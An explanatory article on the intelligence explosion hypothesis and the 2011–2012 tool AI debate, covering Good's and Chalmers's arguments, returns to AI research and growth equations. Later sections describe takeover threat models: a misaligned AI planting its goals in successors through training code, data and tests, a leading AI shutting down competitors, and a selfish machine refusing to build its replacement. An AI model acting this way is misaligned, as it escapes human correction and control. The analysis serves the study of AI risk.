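# The Intelligence Explosion and Tool AI: Two Views of the Risk from Advanced AI

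## Two questions about advanced AI: how fast it improves and whether it acts

The intelligence explosion and tool AI are two ideas about what artificial intelligence (AI) could become once it rivals human ability. The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about how fast AI would improve. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that AI able to design better AI would quickly lead to AI far beyond human ability. Tool AI is a proposal to build advanced AI that works out answers and plans and displays them, so that a person makes every decision to act. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed this in 2011 and 2012, while judging whether donors should support an institute that studied the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Many readers therefore took the two ideas for competing answers to one question.

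### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. An example would be a single program that could do almost any office job, from bookkeeping to engineering design, as well as a competent person. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs already far surpass grandmasters, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in physics, business strategy and persuasion as well.

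Older texts do not distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in a draft of their paper *Intelligence Explosion*, required general AI to match or exceed people in virtually all domains. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), used "AGI" for a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, so his argument that an AGI could safely run as a tool is about superintelligence.

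Recursive self-improvement means AI doing work that produces better AI, round after round, with or without humans taking part. For example, a model might write faster training code for its successor, which then does the same for the next model. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates and carries AI far past human ability in a short time. The philosopher David Chalmers describes it similarly in *The Singularity*, as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it can be fast or slow. Writers around 2011 often called a fast one a "hard takeoff", and some defined it as a takeoff that leaves people no time to react.

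An agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. A program that buys and sells shares without human approval is a simple agent. The standard example of a tool is a navigation app, which computes a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it.

Many theorists describe an agent's goal as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to get the highest score it can. The trading program's score might be the account balance at the close of business. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The trading program would be misaligned if its owners wanted honest profits but it tried to raise the recorded balance by any means, including false entries. It would be doing well by a score that leaves out something its owners cared about. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from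 the institute that Karnofsky examined, argues that human values are complex and difficult to specify, which would make such omissions hard to avoid. The worry about superintelligence is that nobody could switch it off, as the owners of a trading program can.

### The institute and the charity evaluator

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that the old name invited confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. "SI", "SIAI" and "MIRI" all refer to the same organization.

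*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, states the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and others at the institute feared an AI that would rewrite its own code until it far surpassed people, while pursuing a utility function that omitted most of what people value. They hoped to prevent this with "Friendly AI", meaning AI with a utility function in reasonable harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed staff early that year and recorded that one of their main research questions was how an AI could keep rewriting itself without changing its overall goal. The question assumes that the AI both improves itself and has a goal to hold constant, two assumptions that Karnofsky later separated.

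The institute was small, with expenses of about $500,000 a year, and $250,000 of the previous year's income had come from one donor, the investor Peter Thiel. GiveWell had until then concentrated on areas such as international aid, but its readers kept asking about the institute. Karnofsky already took the risks of AI seriously before the argument. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

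The 2011 interview ended with a plan for Karnofsky to talk to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By the staff's account, Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. The two spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released, Tallinn puts the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". Amodei suspects that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI are too vague to apply to whatever actually happens. Karnofsky asks why a computer able to calculate the results of possible actions could not simply report them. That question became the main subject of their emails, which continued until 24 June. In them, Karnofsky sketched an AGI modelled on Google Maps.

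Karnofsky published his full critique on 11 May 2012 on the discussion site LessWrong, which credits him with coining the term "tool AI". He announced that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute and gave three main objections. He argued that even an agent built to be Friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous, that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents, and that its scenario depended on many specific assumptions. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, had read a draft. He replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing, and he put the complaint about tools in the second group.

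Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2012 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that a superhuman planning tool would raise many of the same design problems as an agent. Muehlhauser replied to the rest of Karnofsky's critique on 10 July. Some years later, Karnofsky changed his mind about parts of the dispute.

### Speed and kind

In his critique, Karnofsky summarises the institute's case from his own impressions, because he knew of no better short statement. The case is roughly that someone may create a vastly superhuman AI within 20 to 100 years, and that this AI will probably have a utility function and try to maximise it. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and people will be unable to stop it. Most utility functions would lead it to destroy what people value, so somebody must work out in advance how to write a safe one.

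The summary in Karnofsky's critique includes the premise that the AI will maximise a utility function, but no premise about how quickly AI will go from human level to far beyond it. Elsewhere in the critique, Karnofsky says that the institute's theory matters only if there is a "discrete jump" to AGI, which he doubts will happen. Someone could share that doubt and still expect AI to be an agent, or expect the jump and still think that tool AI is possible.

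Karnofsky had made the second of these points to Tallinn a year earlier, using arithmetic as an example. Once people worked out how to make computers do sums, computers surpassed humans at sums practically overnight, without rewriting their own code. He thought that if people came to understand prediction equally well, a machine might just as suddenly become far better than any human at forecasting the results of actions, and still only calculate and report. A fast takeoff, he wrote, need not be unsafe. Tallinn said he had not considered this scenario, and asked whether such an algorithm would really be easier to devise than a system that improves itself.

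Yudkowsky's list, in his reply, of what a designer must weigh also separates the added risk of letting a program modify itself from the added risk of letting it act without passing its plans through a human. An AI could improve quickly or slowly, and it could be a tool or an agent, which gives four combinations.

| | Agents | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast improvement** | A misaligned superintelligence that nobody has time to correct | Overwhelming power for whoever first controls the tool |
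| **Slow improvement** | Misaligned agents, with time to find and repair their faults | Misuse and error, with time to build safeguards |

The institute feared AI that improves quickly and acts as an agent, and Karnofsky was, if anything, more pessimistic about this case. Tallinn feared any hard takeoff because people could neither correct its course nor reverse it. Karnofsky imagined a team that had designed a Friendly superintelligence and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He offered this figure as an intuition and admitted that he had no tight argument for it. Both sides agreed that combining fast improvement with agents would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether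 it could be avoided.

If AI improves quickly but remains a tool, the danger comes from the person using it. Karnofsky conceded to Tallinn that his Google Maps AGI would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. Someone who switched one on a day before anyone else did could use it to design superweapons and take control of the world. This could happen even if the machine had no misaligned goal, so research into giving machines good goals would do little to prevent it. Karnofsky thought such a system would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks and balances, which makes the danger a problem of security and politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines dangers of this kind. It considers a century of technological progress compressed into a few years,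 and the challenges it lists include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies.

If AI agents improve slowly, there is time for the testing that Karnofsky found missing from the institute's plan. People could watch agents go wrong while they are still weak, and change the designs. But slow improvement does not give an agent the right goals, and a good record may mislead. Tallinn quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that a dumb system becomes safer as it gets smarter, but "when smart, smarter is more dangerous". If Bostrom is right, years of improving behaviour in weaker agents would be poor evidence about stronger ones, and people might not use the extra time to fix a problem because they would not know it existed.

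Slow improvement with tools is closest to what Karnofsky expected. He told Tallinn that in any given field, including the study of intelligence, a human working with a computer should surpass unaided humans before a computer does so alone. He expected that by the time anyone could build an AGI, people would have much better tools for thinking about its safety. He did not call this future harmless, but it resembles the history of other powerful technologies, in which people have discovered many of the dangers through use and then devised protections.

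### Why the two views became rivals

A person can consistently expect an intelligence explosion and also favour tools. But the 2012 dispute was partly about whether donors should fund the institute, and on that question the two views led to opposite conclusions. The institute wanted to work out how to give a self-improving agent the right goals. Karnofsky argued from the software of the day that tools are the normal way to build AI. If he was right, the institute was preparing for a machine that nobody needed to build. He added that its work could increase the danger by encouraging people to build Friendly agents. Yudkowsky replied that the work would not be wasted, because designing a safe tool would require nearly the same skills.

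Many of the people Karnofsky had discussed AGI with believed that it would almost certainly come from an AI rewriting its own source code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. If they were right, the answer to how fast AI improves would also settle whether it acts. Karnofsky rejected both claims. He suggested that a tool could go through a powerful process of self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds and yielded a new tool. He also expected the ability to make such improvements to arrive with AGI or after it, in which case people would already have a strong tool before any explosion began.

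Tallinn doubted that people would leave a tool AI unchanged for long. He argued that the obvious use for a brilliant planning tool is to ask it how to improve its own code. Groups with competing tools would also be under pressure to reduce the time their tools spent waiting for human instructions. And a short "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. If improvement is explosive, the period of safe tools may therefore be brief, perhaps too brief for people to act on what they learn from the tools about safety. If improvement is slow, that period could last for years. Using tools may also slow improvement, since a person must review each proposed change before the next round begins.

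By the end of the emails, each man thought the other's forecast rested on too many assumptions. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be at least 99% certain that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another class. Tallinn put the chance of all three being true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after weighing further evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view. He thought narrower AI would most likely overtake the institute's work before any AGI existed. Another strong possibility was that the whole framework was wrong, and he gave most of the remaining probability to tools. He thought the institute's scenario depended on a long chain of questionable steps.

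Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophical questions, such as how to act on low probabilities, and social ones, such as how people would be likely to use a given sort of AI. Tallinn saw little value in this diagnosis. He wrote that they had found one concrete disagreement, about how probable the tool scenario was, and that it was enough to explain why he gave money to the institute and Karnofsky advised against it.

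## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The scenario that Karnofsky doubted goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

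Later writers often end the quotation there, but Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Even so, he wrote in his abstract that human survival depended on building it early. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. He would not guess how later ones would work, because machines would design them.

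Good's reasoning depends on four premises:

1. AI will surpass people at designing AI.
2. A better designer of AI produces better AI.
3. Each new AI can repeat the step and produce one better than itself.
4. Nothing stops the process until AI is far past human level.

If all four premises are true, AI ends up far beyond human ability, but the premises don't determine how long this takes. Good also starts from a stronger assumption than his conclusion requires. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that an AI could begin the process by being very good at computer science while remaining poor at, for example, charming people. Yudkowsky's upper limit on the ability needed was an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster than any human team and in greater numbers. If that AI could not design something better than itself, he reasoned,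 people could not either. He guessed that the process would start well below that level.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part is false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

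- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, both deliberately cautious figures. Each premise also applies only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

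The premises about AI and AI+ support Good's claim that AI will surpass people at designing AI. Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. Neither reason establishes when AI will arrive. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades, and he acknowledged that AI researchers had long made optimistic predictions that failed.

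The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this part of his argument looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Someone could still object that human intelligence is at or near a limit, but Chalmers saw little reason to think that evolution had recently reached one.

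The step from AI+ to AI++ contains Good's premises about better designs and repetition. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. It can design a more intelligent system than people can. If design ability grows in proportion to intelligence, its successor will be another 10% more intelligent, and so on. At that rate, the 49th system would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

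Good's argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers describes a case in which the thesis fails, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every system in that series is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires, yet the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. An explosion therefore requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, as well as that better machines design better machines.

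Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds the thesis somewhat plausible. The difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, he suggests, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it compares what two people could build and does not measure how much better each new designer would be at building the next. Chalmers also notes that the thesis need only be true of one type of system that people can build, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

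It is also unclear how to measure intelligence. Chalmers observes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first. He therefore restates it without a general measure of intelligence. The restated argument needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, one that makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with more of the same capacity. Programming ability might be an example. If it explodes, any other ability that rises with it will explode too. Scientific ability might rise with it and wisdom might not, but Chalmers considers the strength of these connections an open question. An explosion could therefore produce AI that is extraordinary at only some tasks.

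The remaining premise is that nothing stops the process, and Chalmers thinks it is the most likely to fail. People might decide not to build AI+, or forbid others to. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first. An AI+ might also decline to create a successor. Good (1962) had noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

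### The case from returns and human evolution

Chalmers left open how large the gains from each generation would be. Yudkowsky made this the central question and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

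Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could raise *k* in small steps and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes because he understood the multiplication and the delay. Nobody has a comparable understanding of AI that improves AI. The reactor shows how much can depend on a small difference in returns or in the time each round takes, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI.

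He then describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each improvement takes far more work than the last, and self-improvement soon slows to a stop. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up the whole economy, but slowly enough that people have some chance to react. The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent in this debate, expects something like this. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short, so one AI may improve enormously before anyone can respond.

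Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But in the fossil record, the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

Yudkowsky's second clue is brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a smaller brain do the same thinking for less energy, and extra thinking were of little use to the animal, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and use the saved energy elsewhere. But the brains of human ancestors grew, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky infers that an AI with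 better algorithms might likewise get more out of each additional computer, though he admits that the brain data are very weak evidence of how much more.

He also argues that engineers should find the work easier than evolution did. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. Natural selection also cannot look ahead, whereas engineers can redesign a whole system at once. If a process this slow, with no foresight, produced human intelligence without the task becoming steeply harder along the way, he sees no reason to expect a steep rise in difficulty just above the human level.

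His last step is to explain why AI should improve faster than human ancestors did. Natural selection never used the brains it had produced to design the next ones. People have since invented writing, science and computers, but still cannot use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use every gain in ability to make the next one. Yudkowsky therefore expects either a "bottleneck", in which an AI is too weak to improve itself much without human help, or a "breakthrough" into rapid growth, with only a narrow range in between.

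A reader might object that human success came from crossing a one-time threshold. Language let people build on one another's discoveries, which chimpanzees could not do. On this view, the moon landings show the power of accumulated knowledge but little about what a better brain would add. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that they are all in the past. People still cannot copy a skill directly from one mind to another or make a thousand duplicates of their best scientist, but AI systems might be able to.

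The evolutionary evidence counts against a barrier just above human intelligence, so it supports the premises about better designs and repetition. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because natural selection may have concentrated much more heavily on brains in later human ancestors than in earlier ones. Progress could then have stayed steady even as further improvements became harder. Yudkowsky replies that the difficulty cannot have risen much, because mutations with only tiny benefits seldom spread. But his reply concerns the returns to natural selection up to the human level, while Good's argument depends on the returns to AI research above it. Yudkowsky presented the size of those returns as an open problem.

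### Five ideas that people often confuse

People debating AI often use "singularity", "takeoff" and "self-improvement" interchangeably. Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, while mathematicians use it for something much narrower. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad asks three questions about any such claim: which quantity is supposed to grow, whether its growth accelerates, and whether the result is a break in human history. These questions help separate five ideas.

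| Idea | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AI helping human researchers | AI makes people faster or better at developing AI |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI's work produces better AI, which contributes to the next round |
| Intelligence explosion | The rounds accelerate and carry AI far past human ability in a short time |
| Sudden jump in ability | Ability rises sharply in one step, whatever the cause |
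| Mathematical singularity | A quantity in a model goes to infinity at a definite date |

AI can help researchers without any recursion. For example, a program might find a faster way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI, and then contribute nothing further. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses "recursive self-improvement" even where people do almost all the work and where the gains soon run out. So the fact that a company's AI is improving itself in this sense is very little evidence about whether an explosion is coming.

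Ability can jump suddenly without self-improvement, as Karnofsky's example of computers and arithmetic showed. An intelligence explosion could also unfold smoothly, with no sudden jump, if ability rose along a steepening curve and each model was only somewhat better than the last.

The idea of a mathematical singularity comes from a calculation. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineering. The first doubling takes two years. The AI engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers, who traces this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, calls it a "speed explosion". He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion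 because a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent. Physical limits would prevent infinite growth, and Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects it. He also shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching a date at which it becomes infinite. Good's argument requires only that AI far surpass people, so proving that infinite growth is impossible does not refute it.

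Chess engines are a useful test of these definitions. The best engines play far better than any person, but playing chess well does not help to design a chess engine. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, with a later program called Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers made this improvement by finding better algorithms. Chess engines progressed rapidly to superhuman ability without recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

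A program that learns a game by playing against itself is a harder case. Each version produces the games from which the next version learns, so this is a narrow form of recursive self-improvement. The program may pass the best human players quickly, which could look like a sudden jump to anyone who checks only the start and the end, but then its gains shrink and it levels off. It gets better at playing the game but not at designing learning programs, and it still learns by the method people wrote. Yudkowsky gives the similar example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run more efficiently. Running the compiler on its own code may make it faster, but doing so repeatedly does not start an explosion.

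The last case is a model that writes code for its successor. If people choose the research direction and the model only saves them time, it is helping human researchers. The process becomes recursive self-improvement if the successor is better and does more of the work on the model after it. Good's argument applies most directly to this case because skill at AI research, unlike skill at a board game, is the ability that produces the next gain. The process would become an intelligence explosion only if the rounds sped up or brought larger gains, and continued until AI was far past human ability. AI companies already use AI to write code for new models, but that alone is not enough to tell a modest, lasting speed-up from the beginning of an explosion.

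### Why speed would raise the risk

Yudkowsky says that the outcome of a fast takeoff would depend on the AI's goals, and an AI that shared human values might do a great deal of good very quickly. But speed is dangerous because it leaves people fewer chances to notice and fix a problem. Ord describes four ways this could happen.

Safety research might not keep up. Suppose that, at the present pace, a dangerous AI is ten years away and researchers need five years to learn how to make it safe. They would finish with five years to spare. If AI makes the development of new models ten times as fast but does not speed up safety research, the dangerous AI arrives after one year, when the researchers still have four years of work left. If safety research also becomes ten times as fast, they finish in six months, with six months to spare. The danger depends partly on whether AI helps safety research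 as much as it helps other AI research. Ord thinks it would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Even if it helped both equally, companies would still need time to deliberate and governments would need time to respond. The example does not require progress to keep accelerating. Ord thinks a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year, would be enough to create many of the same dangers.

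Rapid improvement also removes the chance to learn from moderately capable systems. When each model is only a little better than the last, people might catch an AI deceiving them over an invoice before they trust a successor with a power grid. If improvement speeds up but companies release models at the same intervals, each release is a larger step. The model that would have revealed the fault may never leave the laboratory, where it may exist for only a few days before a better one replaces it. A sudden jump in capability from any other cause would have the same effect. More frequent releases would make the steps smaller but would not give people more time to study each model.

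A third danger comes from letting AI build AI. A misaligned model that does most of the work on its successor would help to write the training code, choose the training data and design the tests, and it could use any of these to give the successor its own goals. If nobody notices, the successor could do the same to the next model, and so on through every later one, while the work becomes harder for people to check. Yudkowsky argues that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to try this, since a successor that shared the goal would help to achieve it. Chalmers raises a more hopeful possibility, that if people give the first systems good values, those systems may pass them on.

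This danger requires an AI that has lasting goals and knows how to pass them on. A misaligned AI that did not know how to control its successor's goals would have the same problem people have now and might, like Good's selfish machine, prefer not to build a successor. That could slow the process for a while, but people would be relying on the caution of a misaligned system.

The fourth danger is that the leader may get so far ahead that no one can restrain it. If two companies are three months apart, the follower can usually see what the leader has done and copy it. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. Yudkowsky imagines an extreme case in which a seven-day lead is enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors. Bostrom calls this kind of position a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology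 and other resources that would let its holder take complete control of the world. The holder could be a misaligned AI or people in control of an obedient one.

Whether a lead grows in this way depends on how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky illustrates this with countries and species. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could adopt technology that others had already developed. Chimpanzees could not adopt the genetic improvements of human ancestors, so they fell further behind. In AI, rivals could catch up if companies published their methods or had them stolen, but the leader would probably pull further ahead if it kept its methods secret or if its improvements worked only in its own systems. Yudkowsky expected a single leader, mainly because he thought the returns would be large enough to outweigh everything else.

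Many people who expect gradual progress also expect it to prevent any one project from dominating, because rivals only slightly less powerful will always be able to form coalitions against the leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes this. One reason to doubt it is the arithmetic of a three-month lead, which involves a faster pace but no sudden jump. Competition between several powerful AI systems might not be safe either. Good wrote in 1962 that there should eventually be only one such machine, an "oracle" under United Nations control, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world, for example by starting a war that destroyed both human civilisation and itself.

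## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Good's argument depends on how large the gains from each new AI system are, as Chalmers's example of shrinking gains showed. Economists and AI forecasters have since restated the problem with equations from the study of economic growth. In the simplest version, whether self-improvement accelerates or fades depends on one number, which researchers have tried to estimate from past progress in software. Most of their estimates are too uncertain to rule out either outcome.

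### The simplest equation

Let A be a measure of how good an AI system is, and suppose that AI does all the work of improving AI. The speed at which A rises then depends on A itself. The simplest equation for this is:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is how fast A is rising, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and A^p is A raised to the power p. If p is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, it improves four times as fast.

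The value of p determines how A's doubling time changes as A grows. A has twice as far to go from 2 to 4 as from 1 to 2, but it rises 2^p times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2^p times as long as the one before.

| p | Growth of A | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a straight line | 2 times the last |
| 0.5 | With the square of time | 1.41 times the last |
| 1 | Exponential | Same as the last |
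| 2 | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a definite date | Half the last |

If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, A goes to infinity after two years. Ord compares this with exponential growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An exponential curve often describes the start of a process well, even if the process later levels off. A hyperbolic curve could likewise describe AI progress over a large range of ability before some limit slows it.

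If p is below 1, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. At p = 0.5, for example, A will eventually pass any level, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. In this equation, self-improvement fades by slowing down, without ever reaching a limit. A limit on AI would have to come from something the equation leaves out.

### Researchers who duplicate work and ideas that get harder to find

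The simple equation gives no reason why p should have one value and not another. Most recent models take their reasons from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β stand for two obstacles to progress.

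The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, because 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, which economists call "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β), so a positive β means growth slows as technology advances. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, also grew.

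AI could change this, because better software can itself create more researchers. Suppose that AI does all AI research and that the total computing power, C, stays fixed. Let A now stand for efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour that AI can do with each unit of computing power. If engineers halve the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. The total research labour is therefore:

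L = CA

Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, this is the simple equation again, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Economists usually express the same condition as a ratio, the returns to software research:

r = λ/β

Growth accelerates when r is above 1. The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, for instance, doubling the effort makes AI four times as efficient. So if the number of researchers keeps doubling at regular intervals, efficiency settles into doubling r times in each interval.

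Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 as most economists define it and 1.1 in Ord's notation. Under both definitions, r is above 1 in exactly the same cases.

### A worked example

The following figures are only illustrative. Let T be the time the first doubling of efficiency takes after AI takes over all AI research, and let λ be 0.6.

Suppose β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. But ideas have become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. Together, they raise the growth rate by about 7%, so the next doubling takes 0.933 times as long. Ten doublings, which make AI 1,024 times as efficient, take about 7.5T.

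Now suppose β is 0.75. The extra researchers help just as much, but ideas are harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.59. Growth slows, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 16.7T. If T were six months, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in less than four years with β at 0.5 and in more than eight years with β at 0.75.

| Doublings of efficiency | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
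|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4T | 5T | 6.2T |
| 10 | 7.5T | 10T | 16.7T |
| 20 | 11.2T | 20T | 63.9T |

With β at 0.5, the doubling times add up to about 14.9T, at which point efficiency would become infinite. With β at 0.75, the twentieth doubling alone takes more than 7T. Yet the two cases look fairly similar over the first five doublings, even though AI is by then 32 times as efficient. Someone watching the early stages with imperfect data might not be able to tell them apart.

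An r above 1 is enough for growth to accelerate, but the acceleration could be too gradual to resemble the explosion that Good described. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation, and in one of its calculations λ exceeds β by 0.39. The growth rate then becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings of efficiency. In the example above, where λ exceeds β by only 0.1, the same increase would take about 33 doublings.

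### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all AI research with fixed computing power, so researchers have looked at how much software improved in the past as people put more work into it.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. The paper measures efficiency by converting Stockfish's gains in Elo, the standard chess rating, into the extra computing power that would have produced the same gains. It measures research effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% and the number of tests by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a quick estimate of r, about 2.4.

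But the division is reliable only under certain conditions, such as when effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily for a long time. The three researchers therefore also fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency. They allowed for random variation and sudden jumps, including a large one in 2020, when the engine began using a neural network to evaluate positions. This method gave an r of 0.83, below the threshold of 1, whereas the division had given a value above it. The standard error was 0.15, so the second method doesn't rule out a value above 1 either.

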